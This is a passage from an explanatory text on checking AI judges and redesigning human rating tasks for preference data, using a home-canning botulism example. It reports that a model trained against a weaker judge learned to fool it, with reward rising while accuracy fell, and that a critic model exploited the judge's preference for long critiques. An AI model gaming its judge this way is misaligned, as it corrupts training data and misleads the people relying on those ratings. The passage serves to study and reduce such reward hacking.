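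The danger grows when a model trains against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its solution correct. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, so it was learning to fool the judge. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3% accuracy.

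The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer, which sometimes left too little room for a clear objection.

People can check a model judge's work, but which errors they find depends on which answers they review. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators reviewed only the transcripts in which a model judge had flagged at least one error. This saves a lot of effort and shows how often the flags are right, but it can't reveal the errors the judge missed. Missed errors are more dangerous for preference data, so people should also review a random sample of answers the judge approved.

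### A rating task, redesigned

Suppose a user asks how long to boil jars of green beans so that they will keep in a cupboard. Answer A takes 300 friendly words to recommend three hours and explain that long boiling kills bacteria. Answer B correctly says, in 60 words, that boiling water doesn't get hot enough to destroy the spores that cause botulism, so the jars need a pressure canner. In the usual task, a rater who has never canned anything has three minutes to read both answers and click on the better one. Many raters would probably choose A because its explanation sounds reasonable.

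A developer could change the task as follows:

1. The rater sees only the question, and either writes a short answer or marks "don't know".
2. The rater reads a page from an official canning guide and writes down what it says about boiling. The two answers are still hidden.
3. A model lists the factual claims from both answers in the same plain wording, without saying which answer each came from. The rater marks each claim as supported, contradicted or not covered, and copies the sentence from the guide that settles it.
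4. A critic model makes one objection to each answer, in at most 100 words and with a quotation. The rater marks whether the quotation supports the objection.
5. The rater sees the original answers for the first time and scores them for clarity and warmth.
6. The developer stores accuracy and style separately. An answer with a contradicted safety claim can't win, however warm it is. If the guide doesn't cover an important claim, the pair goes to a food-safety specialist.

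If rating with the guide takes ten minutes instead of three, using it for every prompt would more than triple the cost of rating. Using it for one prompt in ten would raise the cost by about 23%. Someone has to pick those prompts and find the right page of the guide, and a model doing either job can make mistakes. If the page is out of date, careful raters will consistently copy its error into the data.

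Some of the steps may also be useless. The developer could leave out one step at a time for randomly chosen raters and compare how often each group accepts the wrong answer on seeded pairs. If raters do just as well without the critic, the developer can drop it and save a minute per pair. The developer needs to repeat the comparison every few months, since raters improve with practice and newer models make different mistakes.
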